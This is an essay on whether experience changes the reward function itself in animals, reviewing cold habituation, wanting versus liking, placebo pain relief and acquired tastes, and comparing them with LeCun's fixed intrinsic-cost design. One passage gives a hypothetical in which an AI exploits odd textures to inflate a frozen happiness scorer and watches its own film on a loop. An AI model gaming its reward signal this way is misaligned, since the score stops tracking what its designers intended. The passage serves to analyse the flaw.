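# Learned changes in pain, hunger and pleasure, and the assumption that reward is fixed

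## What it means to say that reward is fixed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Reward here is a number the program receives at every step, high when things go well for it and low when they go badly. Textbooks usually explain reward by comparison with animals, in which pleasure corresponds roughly to high reward and pain to low reward. Neuroscientists, in turn, use the mathematics of reinforcement learning to describe how the brain responds to food, drugs and the cues that precede them.

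The programmer normally writes the rule that produces the reward, and the program cannot change it. A chess program that earns a point for a win, for example, cannot start giving itself a point for a draw. It is harder to tell whether the rule is fixed in animals. People acquire a taste for black coffee, feel less pain after a sugar pill, and come to enjoy cold water that once made them gasp. Experience has clearly changed something about their pleasure or pain, but it may have changed the rule itself or only what they expect, perceive or need. The difference matters for any AI design that uses animals as its model of a fixed rule.

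### An unchangeable cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), published when Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, describes one such design. The agent's basic drives all sit in one hard-wired module, the intrinsic cost, which outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort at that moment. Pain makes the number high, pleasure makes it low or negative, and hunger also affects it. In a robot, the number might depend on excessive force on a limb, dangerous heat or a low battery. The intrinsic cost is therefore a reward function with the sign reversed. A separate trainable module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

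LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning", and adds that nobody should be able to modify it from outside. He explains briefly that without this protection the agent's behaviour might collapse, or drift uncontrollably towards bad behaviours. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months earlier, also separates an untrainable cost from a trainable critic. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later collected the paper's specific statements about the intrinsic cost module (Byrnes, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*), and they contain no further argument for immutability.

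There are two separate claims here, and the first is a factual one about animals. LeCun likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotions, and suggests that pain, pleasure and hunger may come from brain structures with a similar role. He suggests that fear and elation may come from structures that resemble the critic. LeCun hedges the comparison and does not state outright that an animal cannot relearn what hurts, which would follow only if the brain structures were as immutable as the intrinsic cost module. Singh, Lewis and colleagues are more direct in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They match the rewards of reinforcement learning to an animal's primary rewards, which work through processes that evolution has hard-wired, and learned predictions of reward to secondary rewards.

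The second claim, about design, is that an agent will behave more stably if learning cannot change its basic reward function. Together, the two claims can be called the immutable reward assumption. Either could be false while the other is true. If animals do change their reward functions and mostly stay sane, immutability is not necessary for stability. It is not sufficient if their reward functions never change and some animals still become addicted. An engineer could also have good reasons to want a fixed module even if no animal has had one.

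### Signal, function and forecast

Everyday talk of "reward" runs together several things that the argument has to keep apart. A bar of chocolate is a reward in the ordinary sense, but it is only an object. The reward signal, r, is the amount of good or bad that the brain or program registers at a given moment, such as the pain felt now. The reward function, R, is the rule that produces the signal:

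r = R(x, h)

Here x is the sensory input, such as information about cold from the skin after the nervous system has processed it, and h is the state of the body, such as its core temperature or how recently it has eaten. The state of the body matters because, as Singh and colleagues point out, food's appeal depends on how full the animal already is. The tenth pancake gives less pleasure than the first, and a change in h can explain this without any change in the function.

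Singh and colleagues also stress that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal. Standard reinforcement learning defines the computation of reward as outside the agent, because reward sets the task, and a learner that could alter it arbitrarily would have no task left. A programmer can enforce this convention, but for an animal it is a hypothesis. The circuits that compute pain and pleasure are in the same body as the circuits that learn, and only experiments can show whether learning changes how pain and pleasure are computed.

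The value function, V, is a learned forecast of future reward. In the simplest case V(s) is the total reward that the learner can expect from situation s onwards. A common method for learning it uses the prediction error, δ, which Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, writes in essentially this form:

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

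The learner then moves V(present situation) a small step in the direction of δ. There is substantial evidence that some midbrain dopamine neurons signal this error.

The value and reward of an experience can differ, even in sign. Suppose that sitting in cold water has a reward of −4, the warm glow afterwards has a reward of +6, and nothing notable follows. A beginner who doesn't expect the glow gives the water a value of −4. After enough repetitions, the glow has a value of 6, and the water has a value of −4 + 6 = 2. The person now walks to the pool gladly, but the reward in the water is still −4, and sitting in it feels as bad as it did on the first day.

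### Four places where learning could act

The cold plunge is a useful test case because an outward change from dread in January to eagerness in March could happen in four ways.

The arithmetic above describes a change in the forecast. V has risen because the person has learned what follows the water, but the experience of cold has not changed.

An input change alters x, the input to the reward function, even when the outside stimulus stays the same. *Human cold habituation*, a review of how people adapt to cold, describes an experiment in which Leftheriotis and colleagues had people hold a hand and forearm in 5°C water for 20 minutes a day on 30 consecutive days. Afterwards they felt less cold, and their skin stayed warmer during the immersion (*Human cold habituation*). Warmer skin would cause less discomfort even if the reward function had not changed. Attention or expectation might also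 change the input, by altering the signal from the skin before the brain evaluates it.

A state change works through h. According to *Hypoxia gradually augments metabolic and thermoperceptual responsiveness to repeated whole‐body cold stress*, internal body temperature seems mainly to determine whether a given temperature feels pleasant. Someone who steps out of a sauna can enjoy water that would feel miserable to someone already chilled. Learning could play a part if the body came to produce extra heat on the way to the pool, or to defend a different set point (target temperature). State may also include mood, which can make the same temperature feel worse. In the same study, people rated 20°C water as colder and more uncomfortable during the first half hour of later immersions than in the first one, although their skin and core temperatures were similar. The researchers suspected that the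 earlier immersions had worsened the volunteers' general mood.

The last possibility is a function change, in which R returns a different number for the same x and the same bodily state. Evidence for this is much harder to get. In *Acral skin vasoreactivity and thermosensitivity to hand cooling*, seven men underwent five days of intermittent whole-body cold exposure and seven others served as controls. When they then held a hand in cold water for half an hour, hand discomfort had fallen only in the exposed group, while ratings of how cold the hand felt had not changed in either group. A change in R would produce this combination of less discomfort and unchanged sensation. But the groups are tiny, and a coldness rating is a crude measure of all the inputs R might use. The pain result is weaker still. Pain fell by a similar amount in the controls (P = 0.06, against 0.05 in the exposed men,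 with the same effect size), so the cold exposure is unlikely to explain the drop.

An older experiment in *Human cold habituation* comes closer. Eagen had six airmen put one middle finger in ice water for ten minutes, six times a day, for 125 days. By the end, the trained finger hurt much less than the other middle finger, though the two were equally cold during immersion. Skin temperature therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can core temperature or mood, since both fingers belonged to the same man. Either the nerves of the trained finger had come to pass on a weaker signal, which is an input change, or the brain had come to produce less pain in response to the same signal, which is a function change. A pain rating cannot distinguish the two because either would lower it.

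### What would contradict the assumption

On a strict reading, only a change in the function that computes the intrinsic cost counts against LeCun's claim. His design allows for other changes that leave this function the same. The critic's forecasts change as it learns. The agent's condition also matters, since a low battery is supposed to register as something like hunger. And the perception module that supplies the function's input can itself learn.

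LeCun intends the rule to make the intrinsic cost an anchor, and it works well against errors in the critic's predictions. If the critic predicts that a painful situation will be pleasant, the next encounter produces a high cost, and training moves the prediction back toward it. Errors in the input to the intrinsic cost are not corrected this way. The unchanged function turns an incorrect input into an ordinary reward signal, and the critic then trains on that signal as though it were correct.

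Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which engineers train a network to score how happy the people in a video look, freeze it, and install it in an AI's intrinsic cost. An AI that likes high scores might take up film editing, find that certain odd textures make the score shoot up, and then watch its own film on a loop. The score would no longer track happiness, even though nobody had altered the network. The same logic applies to animals. A fixed reward function gives a dependable signal only to the extent that learning cannot change its inputs or the bodily state it takes into account. Changes in inputs and state therefore deserve attention even where the reward function is, strictly speaking, fixed.

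### Wanting and liking

Finding out whether r has changed requires a way to observe it. How hard a person or animal works for something is a poor measure of r, though an obvious one. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, separate "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the two rest on partly different brain systems.

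Much of that evidence comes from the taste reactivity test. An experimenter runs a sweet or bitter solution into a rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat does not have to seek it out, and counts its reactions on video. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when the taste is sweet, and gape and shake their heads when it is bitter. Human infants make similar faces. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical, and Berridge expected rats without it to stop responding to sugar. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the main reward areas did stop eating, drinking and pursuing anything, but they still licked as normal rats do when sugar reached their mouths. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste, and began to gape at it. When the dopamine system was stimulated, rats pursued food harder without liking it more.

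Studies in humans have found similar results. People with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered saline and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

Liking has its own brain chemistry, in which opioids play a large part. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected an opioid drug, and on other days two drugs of different types, into a small region at the base of the rat forebrain. All three increased the rats' licking reactions to sugar. Slightly further to the side, none of the drugs did this, and the opioid drug reduced the reactions a little. The rats showed no such reactions before the sugar arrived, so the drugs had amplified a response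 to taste rather than simply triggering the movements. The result means that the amount of pleasure a taste produces can be adjusted, but because the experiment used drugs, it leaves open whether learning ever adjusts it.

The clean separation between wanting and liking is mainly a finding in rats, and trials in healthy people give a less clear picture. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, and had them squeeze a handgrip to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the arm. Both blockers reduced effort for the milk. Only the opioid blocker reduced positive facial reactions to the rewards that people liked, and the key interaction in the smiling muscle was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither drug changed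 how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, another placebo-controlled trial, the opioid blocker reduced wanting but not liking, while the dopamine blocker had no robust effect on either. In people too, seeking a reward, enjoying it and reporting enjoyment are three different measurements, and they may disagree.

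It is tempting to equate liking with r and wanting with V. Singh and colleagues do see a close parallel between wanting and the slope of the value function. Dayan, however, doubts the other half. What a hungry animal needs from food is nutrition, and the gut takes a long time to assess that. Taste offers an immediate guess. Dayan models the guess as an extra term, φ, in the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(present)] + V(next) − V(present)

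Because φ enters only as a difference, its contributions cancel over a full cycle, so a wrong guess does not distort what the animal finally comes to value. A good guess makes learning faster. In Dayan's simulation, a morsel appeared on 30 per cent of trials and its digestive benefit came several steps later. A learner with an accurate φ found the correct value of the starting situation far sooner than a learner without one. If this account is right, a person who learns to like a new flavour may have revised the guess while the final reward stayed the same. A change in liking is then good evidence that something close to r has changed, but it does not by itself show that R has.

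### Five tests

No single observation separates the four kinds of change, but five questions narrow things down.

One test of whether the reward function itself has changed is whether the change appears when the stimulus is unexpected. Suppose someone who has learned to enjoy cold plunges has a bucket of cold water tipped over them from behind. If their pleasure depended on bracing for the cold or looking forward to the glow afterwards, they won't feel it. A changed reward function would make the cold pleasant with or without warning.

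Another test is whether the plunge stops being rewarding when the plunger no longer expects any benefit. One could persuade the plunger that the practice has no benefits, or arrange for the glow never to follow. Singh and colleagues recount that a learned reward, such as a stimulus that has been linked with food, stops being rewarding unless food keeps following it. The chance to explore a new place stays rewarding without any such link, which is one reason why psychologists gave up the idea that curiosity derives from hunger and other bodily needs.

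How long a learned change lasts is, by itself, weak evidence that reward has changed. After a series of cold-water immersions, the gasping and racing heart that cold water provokes stay subdued for 7 to 14 months, according to the review *Extreme Terrestrial Environments*, though the mechanism is unclear. In addiction, the heightened wanting that Robinson and Berridge describe can persist for months or years while liking stays flat or declines, so a lasting change need not involve pleasure.

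One question is whether the learned change reaches early sensory processing. For pain, this means nociception, the nervous system's processing of signals of actual or possible tissue damage, as distinct from the pain a person feels. If the signal is already weaker in the spinal cord, at least part of the change is in the input to the reward function. Measuring that signal in Eagen's airmen would have tested whether this was true of them.

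One question is whether the altered signal drives new learning. An experimenter could pair the plunge with an unfamiliar scent and see whether the person later seeks out the scent. If someone says they love the water but comes to avoid the scent, their report has changed but the signal they learn from has not. This question bears most directly on the comparison with machines, because LeCun's critic learns only from the output of the intrinsic cost.

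The table sets out what each kind of change would lead one to expect.

| Test | Forecast change | Input change | State change | Function change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears when the stimulus is unexpected | No | Only if it does not depend on expectation | Yes, if the state is already in place | Yes |
| Vanishes without the expectation | Yes, sometimes after relearning | If expectation produced it | If expectation produced it | No |
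| Lasts | Until experience corrects it | Varies | As long as the state does | Yes, without upkeep |
| Reaches early sensory processing | No | Often | Sometimes | Not necessarily |
| Drives new learning | For a while, then fades | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The input and function columns are the hardest to tell apart. An input change that has become permanent and no longer depends on what the person expects differs from a function change only on the fourth row, and only if the input change happens early enough in the nervous system to be recorded.

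## Placebo pain relief

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill or an injection of salt water. People who take one believing it is a painkiller often report less pain, an effect called placebo analgesia. In a nocebo effect, people who expect more pain report more. Both effects help show what learning changes, because an experimenter can keep the painful stimulus the same and measure the nervous system's response at several stages.

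Placebo relief could begin at any of those stages. The spinal cord might pass a weaker signal to the brain, which would be an input change. The brain might receive the full signal but produce less pain from it. Or the person might feel as much pain as before but give a lower rating because the experimenter seems to want one, in which case the reward signal has not changed.

### Expectation and conditioning

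Experimenters can produce placebo relief simply by telling people that a treatment works. They can also use conditioning, giving a real painkiller several times in the same way until the needle and the surroundings bring relief without the drug. Ordinary medicine combines the two, since a patient who expects a pill to work has usually taken pills that did.

Amanzio and Benedetti (1999), in *Neuropharmacological Dissection of Placebo Analgesia*, separated the effects of expectation and conditioning in a study of 229 volunteers. Each volunteer squeezed a hand exerciser twelve times while a tight cuff cut off the blood supply to the arm. The pain then grew until it became unbearable, usually after 13 or 14 minutes. In untreated volunteers, this time stayed the same over four days of testing, so a longer time in another group was unlikely to come from practice.

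One group received salt water that they were told was a powerful painkiller, and they endured pain for longer. Other volunteers received morphine on the second and third days and salt water on the fourth. Those who believed the salt water was more morphine endured pain for longer than they had on the first day. So did those who were told it was an antibiotic and had no reason to expect relief, though their gain was smaller. Conditioning can evidently relieve pain without a conscious belief that relief is coming. It may still depend on some kind of prediction, since the nervous system could treat the needle as a sign of morphine whatever the person believes.

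### The naloxone test

The body makes its own morphine-like substances, called endogenous opioids. Naloxone, a drug doctors use to reverse opioid overdoses, blocks the receptors that endogenous opioids and morphine act on. If a placebo relieves pain by releasing endogenous opioids, naloxone should take the relief away.

In *The mechanism of placebo analgesia*, Levine, Gordon and Fields (1978) gave patients naloxone or a placebo three and four hours after surgery to remove lower wisdom teeth, under double-blind conditions. Some of those given the placebo first were responders, whose pain fell or stayed level, and the rest were nonresponders, whose pain rose. Naloxone given second increased pain only in the responders, raising their average pain to the nonresponders' level.

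*Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect* recounts critics' objections that the study lacked adequate control groups and that naloxone might increase pain by itself. Amanzio and Benedetti's experiment answers the objection about naloxone, at least for arm pain. Volunteers who received it through a hidden line, without knowing they had been injected, tolerated the pain for as long as before. Yet naloxone abolished the relief from expectation alone. It also abolished the relief that followed morphine conditioning, including in volunteers who thought they were getting an antibiotic.

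After volunteers were conditioned with ketorolac, a painkiller that does not act on opioid receptors, naloxone removed only part of the relief when they believed they were getting ketorolac again, and none of it when they believed the injection was an antibiotic. Placebo relief can therefore occur without opioids, and the drug used in conditioning helps determine whether they are involved. Results from other laboratories also vary. *Naltrexone during pain conditioning*, a report of a later drug trial, calls the evidence inconclusive because some studies found that naloxone blocked the relief only partly or not at all.

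Researchers can also check for opioid activity without a blocking drug, by using brain scans. They inject a radioactive tracer that binds to opioid receptors, and less of it binds where the body's own opioids are active. According to The Scientist's *How Does the Placebo Effect Work?*, such scans have shown changes in opioid activity during placebo relief in several brain regions, some involved in controlling pain and others in emotion.

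The naloxone results make it hard to dismiss placebo relief as politeness, because a volunteer who does not know that the syringe contains an opioid blocker has no reason to stop being polite. The results are less useful for showing where in the nervous system the relief occurs, because opioids act at many levels, from the peripheral nerves to the cortex.

### A pathway from the brain to the spinal cord

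The spinal cord is one place where placebos may reduce pain. The periaqueductal grey (PAG), a region of the midbrain, receives signals from the front of the brain and acts on the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), a region of the lower brainstem that sends fibres down to the cord. The review *What goes up must come down* explains that the brain can use this descending pathway to weaken or strengthen pain signals at the first connections between the body's nerves and the central nervous system. It associates placebo effects with weakening and nocebo effects with strengthening.

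Scans suggest that placebos engage the pathway in people. *Activation of the opioidergic descending pain control system* (Eippert et al., 2009) found that naloxone reduced placebo relief and abolished the coupling of activity between the PAG and the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. *Cortico-midbrain-spinal mechanisms underlying placebo analgesia* reports scans of the brain and spinal cord in the same people. Its analysis indicated that expected pain affected felt pain partly through the coupling between the PAG and a segment of the cord in the neck.

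The relief can also be local. University of Sydney's *Placebo pain relief works differently across human body study finds* (2025) reports that up to 61 per cent of participants felt less pain in the area where a placebo cream had first been applied. The upper parts of the PAG and RVM were more active during relief of facial pain, and the lower parts during relief of pain in an arm or leg. A better mood or a general calm should dull pain everywhere, so a change of bodily state is a poor explanation for relief in one area. But activity in the descending pathway does not show how much the signal reaching the brain is reduced.

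### How an expectation can lower felt pain

Many researchers explain placebo relief with Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for combining a prior belief with new evidence. On this account, felt pain is the brain's best estimate of how bad the damage is. It averages the pain the person expects with the signal that arrives from the body, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If m is the expected pain, with variance u, and s is the incoming signal, with variance v, then felt pain p is

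p = (m/u + s/v) / (1/u + 1/v)

Variance measures uncertainty, so a small variance means a confident expectation or a clear signal. Suppose that someone who has just had a placebo cream expects pain of 4 out of 10, with a variance of 1, and the body sends a signal of 7, with a variance of 2:

p = (4/1 + 7/2) / (1/1 + 1/2) = 7.5 / 1.5 = 5

Without the cream, the person would have expected 7 and felt 7, so the expectation of relief removed two points of pain without changing the signal. A vaguer expectation of 4, with a variance of 4, would have reduced the pain only to 6. A nocebo effect works the same way in the other direction. Someone who confidently expects 9 would feel about 8.3.

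The account also predicts that the relief will fade, or extinguish, if the treatment does nothing. The signal was 3 points worse than expected, and this prediction error should make the person expect more pain next time. If the person updates by the same formula, felt pain over four identical stimuli is 5, 5.5, 5.8 and then 6.

Extinction would be slower if the expectation weakened the signal on its way to the brain. If the spinal cord cut the signal from 7 to 5, the prediction error would be 1 instead of 3, and the person would have less reason to doubt the cream. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is a reason for the nervous system not to alter signals early. Doing so could save energy, but it could also produce false perceptions and stop people from learning from their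 bodies' signals.

In this example the formula never changes. The placebo changes the expectation that goes into it, and a fixed reward function with expected pain as an input would behave the same way. This is still a problem for the idea of reward as an anchor, because the expectation changes the feeling that ought to correct it. In the cold plunge example, the water felt as bad as ever, so the feeling could have corrected a mistaken expectation.

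### Two brain signatures

The Bayesian account does not specify where in the nervous system the averaging takes place. To find out, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues used two brain signatures. A signature is a set of weights, one for each of many small volumes of the brain. Researchers multiply the activity a scanner records in each volume by its weight, then add up the results to get a single score.

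The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) tracks the strength of a painful stimulus. It serves as a measure of nociception because it predicts reported pain well and does not respond to several kinds of unpleasant experience that involve no bodily pain. The Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS) captures much of what the NPS leaves out. Its developers took people's pain ratings, removed the variation explained by stimulus strength and the NPS, and trained the signature to predict the rest, using 137 people for training and another 46 for testing. In earlier experiments, the SIIPS helped explain the effects of expectation and a sense of control on pain.

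Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues scanned 392 people from a sample of Colorado twins in what was then the largest single brain-imaging study of placebo relief. They put the same cream on two areas of each participant's skin, describing it on one area as "Prodicaine", an effective painkiller, and on the other as a control cream with no effects. The participants then saw pain ratings, supposedly from earlier participants, that were lower for Prodicaine. Next, the researchers applied a series of heat pulses to both areas, secretly using cooler pulses on the Prodicaine area so that the cream seemed to work.

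During the test in the scanner, both areas received the same heat, between 46.5 and 47.5°C, and the same painful pressure, which the participants had not been trained on. The average heat rating was 0.183 with the control cream and 0.129 with Prodicaine, on a scale where 0.172 means moderate pain and 1 means the worst pain imaginable. This drop was nearly as large as the one from the hottest stimulus to the coolest. The table gives the placebo effects as d, the difference measured in standard deviations.

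| Measure | Heat (trained) | Pressure (untrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported pain | Fell, d = 0.53 | Fell, d = 0.34 |
| NPS | No significant change, d = 0.04 | No significant change, d = −0.02 |
| SIIPS | Fell, d = 0.19 | Fell, d = 0.15 |

The steadiness of the NPS is informative because it did respond to temperature. Going from the coolest to the hottest stimulus raised reported pain by 0.41 standardised units and the NPS by 0.25. Prodicaine lowered reported pain by 0.36 units. If it had reduced the incoming signal, as a cooler stimulus does, the NPS should have fallen by roughly 0.2. The NPS fell by 0.03, and the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a fall of much more than 0.1. In a separate analysis, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues put the odds in favour of no effect on the NPS at 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure.

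The fall in the SIIPS suggests that the placebo acted on later processing, where the brain works out how much a signal matters. This part of the evidence is weaker because the SIIPS also rose with stronger stimuli, despite its name, and researchers have done less to check that it is specific to pain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues leave open whether the fall reflects a passing bias in judgement or something with lasting consequences.

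An earlier pooled analysis of 603 people from 20 studies, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite, had a similar result. Placebos lowered reported pain by 0.66 standard deviations but the NPS by only about 0.08, and the fall in the NPS was significant in just three of the studies. In *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) searched the whole brain in the same 603 people and found small reductions in activity in many regions that respond to pain, including parts of the insula, a fold of cortex that receives nociceptive signals. People who reported more relief also showed larger reductions in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. Zunhammer and colleagues write that these changes may reflect nociception, or emotional and decision-making processes related to it.

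A minority of people might therefore have an early, nociceptive placebo response that averages conceal. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found larger NPS reductions in people who reported more relief, but warn that chance differences between patches of skin could produce the same correlation. If the skin treated with Prodicaine happened to be less sensitive, both the person's pain rating and the NPS would be lower there even if the cream had done nothing.

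In the pressure trials, Prodicaine increased activity in several regions that receive nociceptive signals, including the insula and thalamus, even though people reported less pain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest that this activity may reflect prediction error, because the pressure hurt more than the cream had led people to expect. They also raise the possibility that the threat of pain normally triggers some natural pain relief, which a reassuring cream takes away. On either explanation, the full nociceptive signal was still reaching the brain.

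### Findings in mice and rats

In rodents, researchers can switch particular neurons on and off, and these experiments point to earlier stages of processing. Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, trained mice in a box with two chambers. For three days one floor was a painful 48°C and the other a harmless 30°C, so the mice learned to cross over for relief. On the test day both floors were at 48°C. The trained mice still crossed over, and then took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear up or jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds, and naloxone on the test day abolished it.

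Chen and colleagues traced the effect to neurons that run from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a brainstem relay to the cerebellum. These neurons became more active over the days of training, especially as the mice crossed, but did not respond to painful stimuli themselves. When the researchers silenced the path with light, much of the relief disappeared. When they activated it in untrained mice, the animals took longer to pull their paws away from a hot plate, so the path can reduce reactions to pain even in animals that have not learned to expect relief.

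In *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia*, Neyama, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied rats with lasting pain from a nerve injury. They injected the rats with the painkiller gabapentin on four days and with salt water on the fifth. After the salt water, it took a stronger stimulus to make the rats withdraw the injured paw. The relief depended on cells in the prefrontal cortex that carry opioid receptors and normally inhibit the neurons that excite the PAG. Opioids make these inhibitory cells less active, so the neurons can excite the PAG and, through it, the descending pathway. Artificially activating the inhibitory cells prevented the relief, and suppressing the neurons that run to the PAG reduced it.

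The most direct evidence that nociception itself can fall comes from a University of California San Diego study published in *Neuron* in April 2026. An earlier version, *Top-down control of the descending pain modulatory system drives placebo analgesia* (Livrizzi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), adapted a human placebo procedure for mice. The mice received morphine in a particular setting and later received salt water in a similar one. The researchers measured how long each mouse took to pull its paw away from a painful stimulus (Metko, *How Do Pain Pathways Drive the Placebo Effect?*). The placebo suppressed both nociception and more emotional reactions to pain, and it depended on signals to the PAG from the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. After conditioning, a painful stimulus released more opioids in the PAG than before.

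To test whether these opioids caused the relief, the team used a form of naloxone that becomes active only under light. UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief* reports that placebo and morphine relief both relied on opioid signalling in the ventrolateral PAG, the lower outer part of the region. Training with one type of pain also relieved others, including pain from later injuries. Another group's paper, *Convergent state-control of endogenous opioid analgesia*, reports that neurons in the ventrolateral PAG that release the opioid enkephalin drive placebo pain relief.

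### Why people and rodents might differ

Human and animal studies measure pain differently. People rate how much something hurts, and a change at any stage up to the moment of answering can alter the rating. A quick withdrawal of the paw is largely a spinal reflex, so an experiment that relies on it will mainly detect changes at the spinal cord. Licking and jumping, which Chen and colleagues counted on the test day, involve more of the brain, so it is harder to tell at which stage a change occurred.

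Scanners also image the human brainstem poorly. Zunhammer and colleagues note that many of the 603 scans had data missing from its lower parts, where the RVM lies. Finer scans may point to a different part of the PAG. *Stimulus-independent and stimulus-dependent neural networks underpin placebo analgesia responsiveness in humans* cites an ultra-high-field scanning study in which the lateral PAG, which produces pain relief without opioids, was critical for placebo relief, and the ventrolateral PAG was not. Poor resolution could easily hide activity in the descending pathway, but it does not explain why the NPS stayed level. If the spinal cord had passed on a much weaker signal, the large regions of cortex that contribute to the NPS should have responded less, and scanners image those regions well.

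Differences in training are a more promising explanation. Livrizzi and colleagues gave their mice morphine, while Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave no drug, and Amanzio and Benedetti's results suggest that a placebo tends to recruit the same system as the drug it replaces. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Neyama and colleagues found an opioid mechanism after training with gabapentin, which is not an opioid, and Chen and colleagues also trained their mice without a drug.

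What an animal or person learns to expect may affect pain as much as the drug does. *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain* (Necka, Akintola and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of expectation in 40 volunteers. They first learned that one sound, such as a cymbal, came before intense heat and another, such as a door chime, before mild heat. In some later trials, the same medium heat followed either sound. Volunteers rated it 4.34 out of 10 after the high-pain sound and 2.87 after the low-pain sound. Of two brain-activity measures of pain, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) also changed with the sounds, but the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS) did not.

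The same volunteers also received a placebo cream, with a demonstration in which the researchers secretly turned down the heat. They came to expect substantial relief, 7.24 on a scale where 10 was complete relief. In trials without a sound, however, the cream had no effect on average. With it, 21 people reported less pain and 19 reported more. Afterwards the volunteers still rated the cream as moderately effective, which shows that people's overall ratings of a treatment can be an unreliable guide to the pain they felt at the time.

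These results are nearly the reverse of those in the study of 392 people. A cue altered the NPS, but a belief about treatment altered neither the NPS nor, on average, pain. With only 40 volunteers, the lack of a cream effect may be partly due to chance. The cue effect was large, however, and it means that expectation can change nociceptive processing in people as well. Volunteers used the sound to predict the heat itself, whereas the cream gave them an expectation about how they would react to it. In this respect, Chen and colleagues' mice were closer to the volunteers who heard the sound, because the mice had learned that the floor of the second chamber was cool.

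Conditioning people with morphine, then giving them salt water and measuring the NPS and a spinal reflex together, would settle the matter, but none of these studies did this. For now, the best reading is that learned expectation can reduce nociception in mammals, including humans, but that the ordinary relief from a placebo cream arises mostly later in pain processing.

### The five tests applied

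Placebo relief depends on the place or cue with which it was learned, whereas a changed reward function would make the same stimulus hurt less everywhere, with or without warning. Outside the training box, Chen and colleagues' mice were as sensitive to heat, pressure and a painful chemical as untrained mice. When Amanzio and Benedetti tested their volunteers on the final day without an injection, tolerance had returned to its starting level in every group, so the learning had made arm pain less bad only after an injection.

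It is harder to tell whether the relief vanishes without expectation, because people can stop believing in a treatment while another part of the nervous system continues to respond to it. Relief from an openly labelled placebo, which people take knowing that it contains no drug, shows that deception is unnecessary, but patients who have heard that placebos work may still expect to feel better. Amanzio and Benedetti ran a stricter test by telling volunteers that the injection was an antibiotic, which gave them no reason to expect pain relief. The volunteers still felt relief, so conscious expectation cannot be essential. The relief still depended on the injection, which suggests a learned response to a cue rather than a lasting change in how the brain computes pain.

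Extinction also supports the Bayesian account, which predicts that an expectation will weaken as it proves wrong. In Chen and colleagues' mice, the neurons that run to the pontine nucleus were highly active at the first crossing on the test day and much less active by the last, when the mice had found that the second floor was hot too. The recording tracks the expectation, however, and not the pain itself. A change in the reward function would not have depended on the expectation being confirmed.

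Chen and colleagues still found relief at least a week after conditioning. The memory that links a place with relief persists, but the relief itself comes and goes with the cue. The rodent withdrawal results and the human cue results indicate that learning can affect early sensory processing, while the steady NPS in Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues' study indicates that a placebo cream usually does not.

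These studies leave open whether placebo relief affects new learning. An experimenter could adapt the scent test from the cold plunge example by pairing one scent with painful heat on skin treated with a placebo cream, and another with the same heat on untreated skin. If people avoided the first scent less, it would mean that a false belief about the cream had affected the learning system, and that people were underestimating a real source of harm.

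## Acquired tastes

An acquired taste, such as a liking for chilli or black coffee, is a more promising candidate for a lasting change in the reward function than placebo relief. It can last most of a lifetime and involves no deception, whereas placebo relief needs a cue and tends to fade when an inert treatment is repeated. Researchers also know roughly what reactions to tastes are like before learning changes them, because they can film how newborn babies and laboratory rats respond.

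### What is present at birth

Humans and rats start life with only a few general reactions to taste, such as liking sweetness and disliking bitterness, according to *The convergence of psychology and neurobiology in flavor-nutrient learning* (Myers, 2018). People learn through experience to enjoy most of the flavour of a curry or a pepperoni pizza. Flavour combines taste (sweet, salty, sour, savoury and bitter) with smell, texture and any irritation of the mouth.

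The licks and gapes of the taste reactivity test are innate. *Taste* (2011), a textbook chapter, describes them as reflex-like, and bitter tastes make even amphibians gape. In 1978 Grill and Norgren found that rats without a forebrain still accept some tastes and reject others. Brainstem circuits must therefore be enough to sort good tastes from bad, though the behaviour of such animals may not be entirely normal. These circuits are perhaps the closest thing in an animal's brain to LeCun's intrinsic cost module.

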